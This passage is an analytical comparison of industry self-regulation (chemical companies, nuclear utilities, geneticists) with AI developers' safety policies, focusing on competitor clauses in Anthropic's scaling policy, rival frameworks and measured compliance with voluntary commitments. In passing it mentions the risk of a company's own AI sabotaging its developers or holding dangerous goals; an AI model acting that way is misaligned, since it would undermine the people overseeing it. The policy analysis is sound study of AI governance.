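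King himself is more positive. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says the association added outside checks and a system for disciplining companies, and he thinks these helped. But his main environmental evidence is an article from 2005, the year certification began, so it can hardly show what certification did.

The result may have been disappointing because auditors certified only that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, and didn't limit what it could emit. Government rules also grew to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13 percent in 1988 to 75 percent by 2002, according to an earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), so non-members had to do most of the same things. The association had threatened from the start to expel members, but critics doubted the threat because nobody had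 ever seen it carried out. The chemical case therefore shows little about what would happen if auditors measured results and the association expelled the worst members.

### Nuclear operators who graded one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the utilities that owned nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to inspect one another. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees named his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, after the remark.

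The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. In about 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, the system worked like this:

1. Every two years a team of about 20 people inspected each site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and a third were staff of other utilities who came for that inspection only. They spent two weeks at the plant.
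2. The team reported to the plant's managers and its owner's chief executive, who had to explain how they would fix each problem. INPO passed useful lessons to other plants without naming the site.
3. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO announced only the plants with a 1.
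4. The utilities' mutual insurer looked at the grades and charged well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to prove to the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none ever tried.
5. INPO told the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission about serious problems at particular plants. The regulator carried out its own inspections and could shut a plant down.

INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, but inspectors softened their language because chief executives worried about the consequences of blunt criticism. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and its chief executive said discussions became more candid (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). The utilities kept the details secret but compared grades openly among themselves, and one chief executive called the annual meeting "management by embarrassment".

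The meeting gave chief executives both of the expectations Bicchieri describes. Each one learned how well the others were running their plants. Because 80 to 90 percent of sites received a 1 or a 2, he usually heard that most were doing well. He also saw how the others treated an executive whose plants were not doing well. Praising the best plants at dinner may have worked like the happy face on the electricity notes in San Marcos.

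Embarrassment was not always enough to make a company fix its plant. From 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including staff asleep on the job. The company responded poorly to several inspections and a stern letter from INPO's president. The government regulator then used its power to order the plant shut. INPO assembled a panel of industry executives, which condemned the company's recovery plan, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs.

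This arrangement had unusually favourable conditions. Most utilities sold electricity in their own regions at regulated prices, so a plant that took risks could not win a rival's customers and could earn little extra. An accident anywhere might also lead the public to demand the closure of every plant, because there were other ways to make electricity. The first condition has since weakened. Taylor and Wolak point out that many plants now sell into wholesale markets, where prices averaged $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour but could reach $3,000, as they did in Texas in 2011, against running costs of about $15. At those prices a 1,000-megawatt reactor would earn about $40,000 an hour above its running costs on an ordinary day. During a shortage it would earn nearly $3 million an hour, which would give its owner a strong reason to put off a safety shutdown.

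American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979 and had no further accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. Their output rose from less than half of the maximum in the early 1970s to about 91 percent in 2010. But all the utilities belonged to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals. Changes in government oversight and the transfer of plants to more experienced companies may also explain the improvement. INPO's success is therefore less certain than Responsible Care's failure. Some critics doubted that the regulator was much of a threat to the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, accuses the regulator of giving in to the industry and quotes one of the regulator's officials, who complained in 1987 that it had left the industry to regulate itself.

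### Geneticists who paused, and one who did not

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. These were giving bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed to resume the work under strict rules.

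The pause was easy to keep. It lasted seven months, and the letter that proposed it also called for the meeting that would decide how to end it. Scientists also get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, so a laboratory that cheated would have had to reveal that it had broken the pause or give up the credit. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The NIH funded most of this research and could withdraw its money, so the guidelines were much less voluntary than the pause.

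Commercial rivalry was only beginning. Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of two scientists who had signed Berg's letter. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976. The next year, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The scientist responsible had misunderstood its status, but after discovering the mistake the group kept working with the forbidden clones for a time before destroying them. The university investigated only when rumours spread. Researchers with a valuable product in sight were less strict about the rules, and their colleagues could no longer count on learning of a breach from a published paper.

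The organisers of Asilomar kept the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda. Forty years later the gene-editing tool CRISPR made such engineering practical, and some of the same scientists joined a call for a voluntary ban on changes to human DNA that children would inherit. *Trust in Science* notes that they presented Asilomar as the precedent. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

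He Jiankui's breach did not spread as violations did in the traffic-light experiment. One difference is that nobody punished the people who jumped the light, whereas anyone tempted to copy He could see that he had been punished. His was also a single breach in a field of thousands of researchers, and Gächter and colleagues found that people respond to the share of others who break a rule. Rivals who held back lost nothing, because He had not captured a market they wanted. Many scientists also thought the experiment was wrong whatever anyone else did, and would not have copied him even if he had gone free.

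These explanations are hard to separate because they all applied at once, but the case of the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov is a small test. In 2019, after scientists had condemned He Jiankui but before the Chinese court's prison sentence, Rebrikov said publicly that he wanted to edit embryos too. Disapproval from other scientists had evidently not deterred him, but he needed official permission, and the Russian health ministry called such work premature. For people like him, the restraint that mattered was officials' power to refuse permission.

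### How AI developers compare

| Group | What members could see of one another | What others expected of them | What punished a breach | What a breach could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical companies before certification | What came up at meetings | Progress at each company's own pace | Embarrassment | Lower costs |
| Nuclear utilities | Every plant's grade | A good grade, or an explanation | Dearer insurance, dismissal of managers, shutdown | Little, while prices were regulated |
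| Geneticists in 1974 | Published experiments | A short pause | Loss of reputation | Being first to publish |
| Scientists able to edit embryos | Announced births | No births from edited embryos | Dismissal, prison | Fame |
| AI developers | Released models and published policies, but little of the testing | Caution from some people and speed from others | Criticism, and perhaps lawsuits or new laws | Customers and a technological lead |

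AI developers most resemble the chemical companies. They write their own targets, largely report on themselves, and can gain a great deal by doing less than they promised. This is a bad sign for commitments without enforcement, as Han and colleagues' model also suggests.

Labs could come to resemble the nuclear utilities if they believed that one company's disaster would ruin them all. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, expects in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, and proposes a specialised mutual insurer partly for that reason. But Taylor and Wolak argue that banks never feared one another's mistakes in this way, because governments considered finance too important to close down. If governments come to think the same of AI, a careless lab will have less reason to fear for the industry,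 and its rivals will have less reason to restrain it.

Banks are another warning about self-policing among direct competitors. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks had badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices.

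INPO's inspections would be difficult to copy. The oil spill commission expected oil companies to resist inspections by competitors who might learn their trade secrets, and to worry that cooperating on safety could break antitrust law. AI labs have both problems, and a rival's engineer who spent two weeks inspecting a lab could learn far more valuable information than one inspecting a nuclear plant. Inspectors from outside the industry would avoid this, but they might lack the expertise and the standing among peers that gave INPO's grades their influence.

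There are good reasons to distrust all these comparisons. Nuclear inspectors could count emergency shutdowns and measure workers' exposure to radiation at plants that changed slowly, but an AI lab may replace its best model several times between inspections two years apart. The geneticists found within a few years that the dangers they had feared were minimal, so they never had to maintain their restraint for long while it was both burdensome and necessary. The utilities and chemical companies organised themselves only after disasters had turned the public against them. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

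The chemical case may also make voluntary commitments among AI labs look less promising than they are. Responsible Care had about 160 member companies by 1996, and a small one could reasonably think that its pollution made no difference to the industry's reputation. King and Lenox draw on an old argument about collective action, that in a small group one or two members may value the common good enough to contribute more than their share. Because there are few leading AI labs, one might decide that preventing a disaster was worth the expense even if others took advantage of its effort. That effort would achieve less wherever the marginal risk argument holds.

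## Competitor clauses in AI companies' safety policies and how they were revised

Several AI companies have written the marginal risk argument, or something close to it, into their safety policies. A clause about competitors shows which beliefs a company will publicly cite as reasons for changing its conduct. The company may have other reasons that it doesn't state, since its executives and lawyers choose the wording and some explanations sound better than others. Revisions are often more informative than any single version because a company that rewrites a promise usually has to explain why.

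### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This condition depended only on Anthropic's own models. In the earlier six-company example, Anthropic seemed to be company A, which complies even if no other company does.

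But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the policy's 2026 rewrite, points out that the company could always revise the policy. The text had also always warned that Anthropic might give up key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), this warning was in a footnote. If another developer endangered the world by passing a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The executive summary simply described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

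Anthropic had already loosened several details of its safety policy for reasons unrelated to competitors. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said the longer interval would avoid rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It also made additions, including new thresholds for weapons and for the automation of AI research.

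On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy.

### Plans for one company and recommendations for all

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the earlier policy as a partial success, saying that it had forced the company to build better safeguards and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic also said that tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and that governments had moved slowly. It added that the safeguards for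 the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

In the policy itself, Anthropic instead emphasizes a "collective action problem" as the reason for the change. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore changed its promise based on what it expected rivals to do.

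Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It keeps the distinction introduced in version 3.0 between what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies' actions and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

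For models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, the two differ little. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections and expects these to meet the industry recommendation. They differ much more for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research:

| Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|
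| Carry out ambitious research projects on security | Show that even teams backed by the most powerful states are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the models |
| Record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats | Show that malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing one |
| Assess the models' behaviour systematically, and find ways round its own safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them | Show that the models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |
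| Publish the findings, with at least one outside review | |

The recommendations describe results, but the plan mostly lists activities, so Anthropic could carry out every activity and still have models that a foreign intelligence service could steal. The American chemical industry's certification scheme had a similar weakness. Much of the plan also appears in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic calls the roadmap's targets public goals, not "hard commitments", though it has promised to report openly on whether it meets them.

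### The three competitor scenarios

Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors", restores some of the stricter obligations under certain conditions. Its first two scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models past its threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence required | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has developed such a model or will imminently do so, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until this exists or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
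| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

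When Anthropic is in the lead, its promise to delay depends on how capable its rivals are, not how careful they are. A company far ahead can wait without losing its position, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" of a lead before the promise applies, but the promise lapses as soon as the company stops believing it has one.

The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures is the closest thing in the document to Bicchieri's conditional preference, since Anthropic will restrain itself if it believes that others do. The condition is an empirical expectation and does not mention what other developers think Anthropic ought to do. The compliance threshold is as high as possible because every relevant competitor has to qualify. Suppose three competitors are close to such a model and Anthropic has a 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence about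 each one's safety. If these chances are independent, the promise has a 34 percent chance of applying, or 17 percent with five competitors. An evaluator with access to all the competitors could improve these odds considerably, since the evidence would then tend to arrive together.

This promise is quite demanding once it applies. A company that always matches or exceeds its careful competitors does not start the gradual decline seen in the public goods experiments. But Anthropic can judge its competitors' safeguards only "as far as we can tell", so it might sincerely match a standard lower than the one they actually meet.

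The two scenarios leave a large gap, because neither promise to delay applies when a careless competitor is close behind. In that case, Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. The promises also do not apply if Anthropic cannot find out how careful a close competitor is. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in and will have to use its judgment. Because both promises require clear or strong evidence, Anthropic is usually free to continue when it is unsure.

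Anthropic partly covers this gap by saying that it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the three scenarios, and that nothing in the appendix prevents it from doing so. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, made this more explicit. A rival deciding whether it can safely slow down would still learn little from this, because it would not know whether Anthropic would pause.

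If every developer adopted the same clause, they could end up in the assurance game's bad outcome. Each would wait for strong evidence that the others could contain the risk, and none would have promised to go first. Anthropic says it intends to invest in showing others that it is safe, which could end the waiting. But one company's evidence would activate another's clause only if all the other relevant developers provided such evidence too. A single holdout might therefore leave a developer with nothing in return for spending heavily to prove its safety.

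The "general upleveling" promise avoids most of these problems because it applies at any level of capability and requires only one competitor to have a better safeguard. It also commits Anthropic to much less. If a competitor found a cheap way to block requests for help with weapons, Anthropic would have to try to match it. If the competitor delayed a launch for six months to run better tests, Anthropic could argue that copying the delay would cost it more.

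### When rivals' models become a reason to proceed

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust as an independent body that can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, and whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

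If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report, not just be notified afterwards. Suppose a new model would create a 4 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe if it were the only one available. Rivals' models already create a 10 in 1,000 chance, and because the same attackers could use any of them, releasing the new model raises the total only to 11 in 1,000. The new model's absolute risk is 4 in 1,000, and its marginal risk is 1 in 1,000. If Anthropic would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 but not 4 in 1,000, its decision depends on the rivals' models, so both bodies must approve the report.

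If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies even partly on this argument, it must also use the report to compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. These requirements make the argument harder to use quietly. They could also help counter self-serving beliefs about rivals, since directors and trustees who do not run the launch may judge competitors more fairly than the people who do.

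The safeguard has several weaknesses. The policy does not assign anyone outside the company to decide whether marginal risk played a "major" role, and Anthropic may remove trade secrets from the public report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The safeguard also does not apply to changes in the policy itself, which the board approves and on which it only has to consult the Trust. It is therefore easier for Anthropic to rewrite a promise by arguing that rivals make restraint pointless than to justify a risk report with the same argument.

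### The research threshold Anthropic says it has met

The promises about highly capable models depend on a threshold that Anthropic has had trouble defining. The threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly in large part because AI is automating research, and this trend seems likely to speed up progress even more. Anthropic counts the doubling whether it has observed it or only expects it. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms together would normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times as effective, which is two years' normal progress.

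Anthropic made this test harder to meet in July 2026. Version 3.1 required progress to be twice as fast as the company would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. Version 3.4 also requires it to be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company has seen without such help. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to 5 units a year, its fastest past rate was 8, and it is now 12. That meets the old test, which requires 10, but not the new one, which requires 16. Anthropic explained that AI tools might only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, in which case it would not expect a runaway acceleration.

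The estimated acceleration was soon close to the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) put it at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

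On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in its amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. As Zinner notes, the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The announcement weakens any suspicion that Anthropic raised the threshold in July just to avoid reaching it.

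The effect on Appendix A is less clear. The appendix applies to highly capable models, while Anthropic has announced an expected change in its pace. On a strict reading, Anthropic still has no model that it has classified as highly capable. But the scenario in which Anthropic leads also covers a company that "will imminently develop" such a model, and a statement based on expected future models could meet that condition. The filing does not identify those models or specify when they will arrive.

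Even on the broader reading, Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Its conduct suggests that it is not confident of such a lead. It withheld some of METR's findings because they could "accelerate other AI developers", and Mowshowitz reads the company's original filing as meaning that the business will lose to rivals unless it automates AI research. If competitors are close, Anthropic has promised to delay only if every one of them can make a strong case for its own safety, and it has not announced evidence that they can. The public record therefore does not show that either promise to delay has come into force. The promise to copy affordable safeguards still applies because it never depended on the threshold.

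The threshold has more definite consequences elsewhere in the policy. It makes Anthropic's own plan for automated research relevant, including the records of critical development work and the tests of its models' behaviour. It also makes an outside review compulsory for any risk report that covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic says only that it is "evaluating the implications" and will publish further reports. Later that month it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed a training run, as its chief executive explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Appendix A allows such steps in any circumstances, so they do not show that the company thought it was obliged to take them.

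### How other companies respond to a careless rival

OpenAI added a competitor clause when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

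Under this clause, OpenAI needs proof that a rival is careless before it may relax its safeguards, whereas under Appendix A, Anthropic needs proof that its rivals are careful before it must delay. If neither company can tell what a third is doing, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place and Anthropic's promise to match others does not apply. OpenAI's clause is therefore better suited to an industry in which companies cannot observe one another's testing, provided that OpenAI's ordinary requirements are strict enough to be worth keeping.

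If a competitor clause lets a company weaken its safeguards when this adds little to the overall risk, one careless company could lower the standard for many. Suppose several developers have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and another releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 2. Each of the others may then drop to just above 2 if it concludes that this adds little to the overall risk. Each might be right about its own effect, since attackers can already use the least protected model. But if the careless company later improves its safeguards, the others will have dismantled protections that would have been useful again.

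In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said more generally that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. It recommended these safeguards for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. Its reasoning was close to what Anthropic gave a year later, but DeepMind did not set out separate scenarios or require standards of evidence.

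Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 defined its thresholds by whether a model would *uniquely* enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. On a natural reading, a new model would not do so if a rival's freely available model already gave the same help. The thresholds would then depend on marginal risk, and a rival's release could raise the level of ability that Meta considers acceptable without any change to its policy. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 instead set some limits as test scores, such as answering fewer than one in 20 of certain dangerous requests. A rival's release does not change these limits, although xAI can rewrite them.

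| Company and version | What rivals' conduct can change | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether it must delay highly capable models | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals are safe |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | How strict its safeguards must be | Confirmed release by a careless rival, little added risk, a public announcement, and better safeguards than the rival's |
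| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it adopts some recommended safeguards | Adoption of similar measures across the field |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as uniquely dangerous | What people can already do without it |
| xAI, August 2025 | Nothing in its numerical limits | Scores on tests of its own models |

Companies revise these documents often, so the four texts from 2025 may differ from later versions. Their dates still show that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both said publicly that a competitor's conduct might affect their safeguards before Anthropic moved its own competitor clause from a footnote to the centre of its policy.

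### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics saw the February 2026 rewrite as a broken promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* called the pledge the safest commitment anyone in the field had made and argued that it failed as soon as it became a disadvantage. On this view, the episode is more worrying because no one needed to lie and Anthropic's reasoning may even have been sound. If a company that cared unusually about safety could not keep such a promise, outsiders have less reason to trust similar promises from companies that care less.

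The critics' case also depends on other people having relied on the pledge. Employees may have joined Anthropic because of it, and legislators may have expected companies to stop on their own before the danger became extreme. Anthropic encouraged some of this reliance because it hoped to start a "race to the top" in which rivals would copy its policy. Anthropic says that rivals did copy it, and that its principles helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union.

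Defenders reply that Anthropic never bound itself in the way people imagined. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledges that it was easy to get that impression, but points to the company's right to revise the policy and its warnings about other developers. A board member quoted by Semafor also defended the move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Keeping the promise might make a catastrophe more likely if less careful companies would take the lead during a pause. Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure by defining the remaining higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but this would have defeated the promise's purpose while making it still look firm.

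The defenders are right about what the text said, but the critics are right that many readers could reasonably have taken the pledge literally. That interpretation matters more for rivals, because a rival decides whether to hold back based on what it expects Anthropic to do, and a prominent pledge to pause can shape that expectation more than a footnote does. If rivals had taken the pledge literally, the February 2026 rewrite was the most damaging kind of departure in the cascade example, because it came from the company that seemed willing to comply alone. If they had read and believed the footnote, they learned much less from the rewrite.

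Theory also offers a good reason to replace an unconditional promise with a conditional one. In the two-lab prisoner's dilemma, a rival that is sure Anthropic will pause gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, so an unconditional pledge gives it no reason to cooperate. A pledge to pause only if the rival does gives the rival a choice between mutual restraint, worth 4, and mutual racing, worth 2. This is why conditional restraint works in Han and colleagues' model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. Anthropic's new text has only part of this advantage, because one rival's restraint does not secure Anthropic's unless all the others qualify too. Both models also let each player eventually see what the other has done.

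It is useful for a company to be honest about when it would pause, because governments can then plan for the cases in which it will continue, and because a broken promise to pause can damage trust in every other safety promise. Anthropic's admission that it cannot achieve some safeguards alone is also a stronger argument for regulation than a promise that suggests regulation is unnecessary. But the rewrite would have been more convincing if Anthropic had kept a firm minimum for the most dangerous models. It promises to describe their risks and to have some reports reviewed, but outside the first two scenarios of Appendix A it does not promise to stop if the risks are too high.

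### Anthropic's reasons and its rivals' responses

In the policy, Anthropic mainly stresses that restraint would achieve too little. It goes beyond the marginal risk argument by claiming that a lone pause could make the world *less* safe, as in the "Saviour's Trap". It also argues that a company that falls behind may lose the means to do safety research. Anthropic hardly uses the argument that a norm loses its force when others ignore it. It does not complain that rivals have treated it unfairly, and it credits two of them with following its example.

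An executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This explanation is harder to classify because it could mean that the commitments would be useless, that they would require too great a sacrifice, or that nobody could fairly demand them. Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

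Cost and feasibility seem to have strongly influenced which promises Anthropic made unconditional. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it says it could introduce alone at reasonable cost, but made no unconditional promise about the harder requirements. It might have drawn the line elsewhere if it had considered only usefulness. Protecting one company's models from theft achieves less when spies can steal a rival's, but preventing a company's own AI from sabotaging its developers removes a separate danger, however careless rivals are. Anthropic plans to work on preventing sabotage and expects to meet its own recommendation for less advanced systems, but it says it cannot guarantee safety by itself for AI that dramatically accelerates research.

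The timing gives some grounds for suspecting that the collective action problem is an excuse. Anthropic rewrote the policy while it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold and, according to Tech Trenches, twelve days after it closed a $30 billion investment round. The situation Anthropic described had not yet arisen, so it was relying on a forecast of rivals' behaviour that also suited its commercial interests, like the convenient beliefs in the die-rolling experiment.

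However, Anthropic did not invent the argument when it needed it, since the competitor clause was already in the policy in 2025, before this threshold became so hard to rule out. Anthropic also made the marginal risk argument harder to use by requiring extra approval and a published explanation. The belief could also be both convenient and true. A rival might take the lead during a pause, and an executive could sincerely believe this while also being glad to avoid the expense. A better test will come if all the close competitors produce strong evidence of their safety, because a company that had been using its rivals as an excuse would then probably find fault with the evidence or revise the clause again.

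No rival is known to have weakened its policy because of version 3.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted the clauses described above 10 and 12 months earlier, so Anthropic's rewrite cannot have caused them. Those clauses could instead have influenced Anthropic, since by 2026 both competitors had warned in writing that their safeguards might depend on other companies. A later revision by a rival would be weak evidence of Anthropic's influence by itself, because companies also rewrite their policies when laws change or their own models approach a threshold. The evidence would be stronger if the rival cited Anthropic's decision or relaxed a requirement that none of its models was close to triggering. Rivals that already had a competitor clause could also respond to Anthropic without changing their policies.

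## Measured compliance with AI safety commitments

Anyone could compare Anthropic's old policy with its new one, but checking whether a company follows its policy is much harder. Several groups have tried to measure compliance, mostly by searching public documents for evidence that companies kept their commitments.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2024 Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the 2023 White House commitments. In August 2025 researchers published compliance scores for all sixteen companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outside experts attack its models, which meant 480 judgments in all. Two researchers made each judgment separately and had to cite a public source. They agreed on 76 percent of the judgments and settled the rest with colleagues. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. The commitments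 never specify, for example, what a company must do to protect children.

The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 83 percent, and Apple the fewest, 13 percent. Some commitments did far better than others:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research societal risks and protect users | 55% |
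| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Use AI for society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The top figure is misleading because half of the sixteen companies make no models that produce sound or images, yet most of those companies received full marks. The eight that do make such models averaged 84 percent. The researchers' summary gives the bottom figure as 17 percent, apparently because it scores Palantir zero on security, while the detailed scores give it full marks. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting their model weights.

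All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scores therefore probably overstate compliance where companies publicise their efforts, and may understate it where they don't.

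### Twelve frameworks, alike in outline

Sixteen companies originally signed the Seoul commitments, and four more joined later. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had safety frameworks in December 2025, including ten of the original sixteen. Six had none, and two had published something narrower. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

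Many of the frameworks appeared at about the same time. METR compared three in August 2024 and had twelve to compare by March 2025. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025, and several companies published their frameworks in the days around it. A week after the summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

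The frameworks have similar outlines. METR found that all twelve include some provision for accountability and some safeguards on deployment, eleven include protection for model weights, and eight include conditions for halting development. But a framework can include a provision without making it demanding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same companies' documents from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that wrote "we may consider" scored lower than one that wrote "we will".

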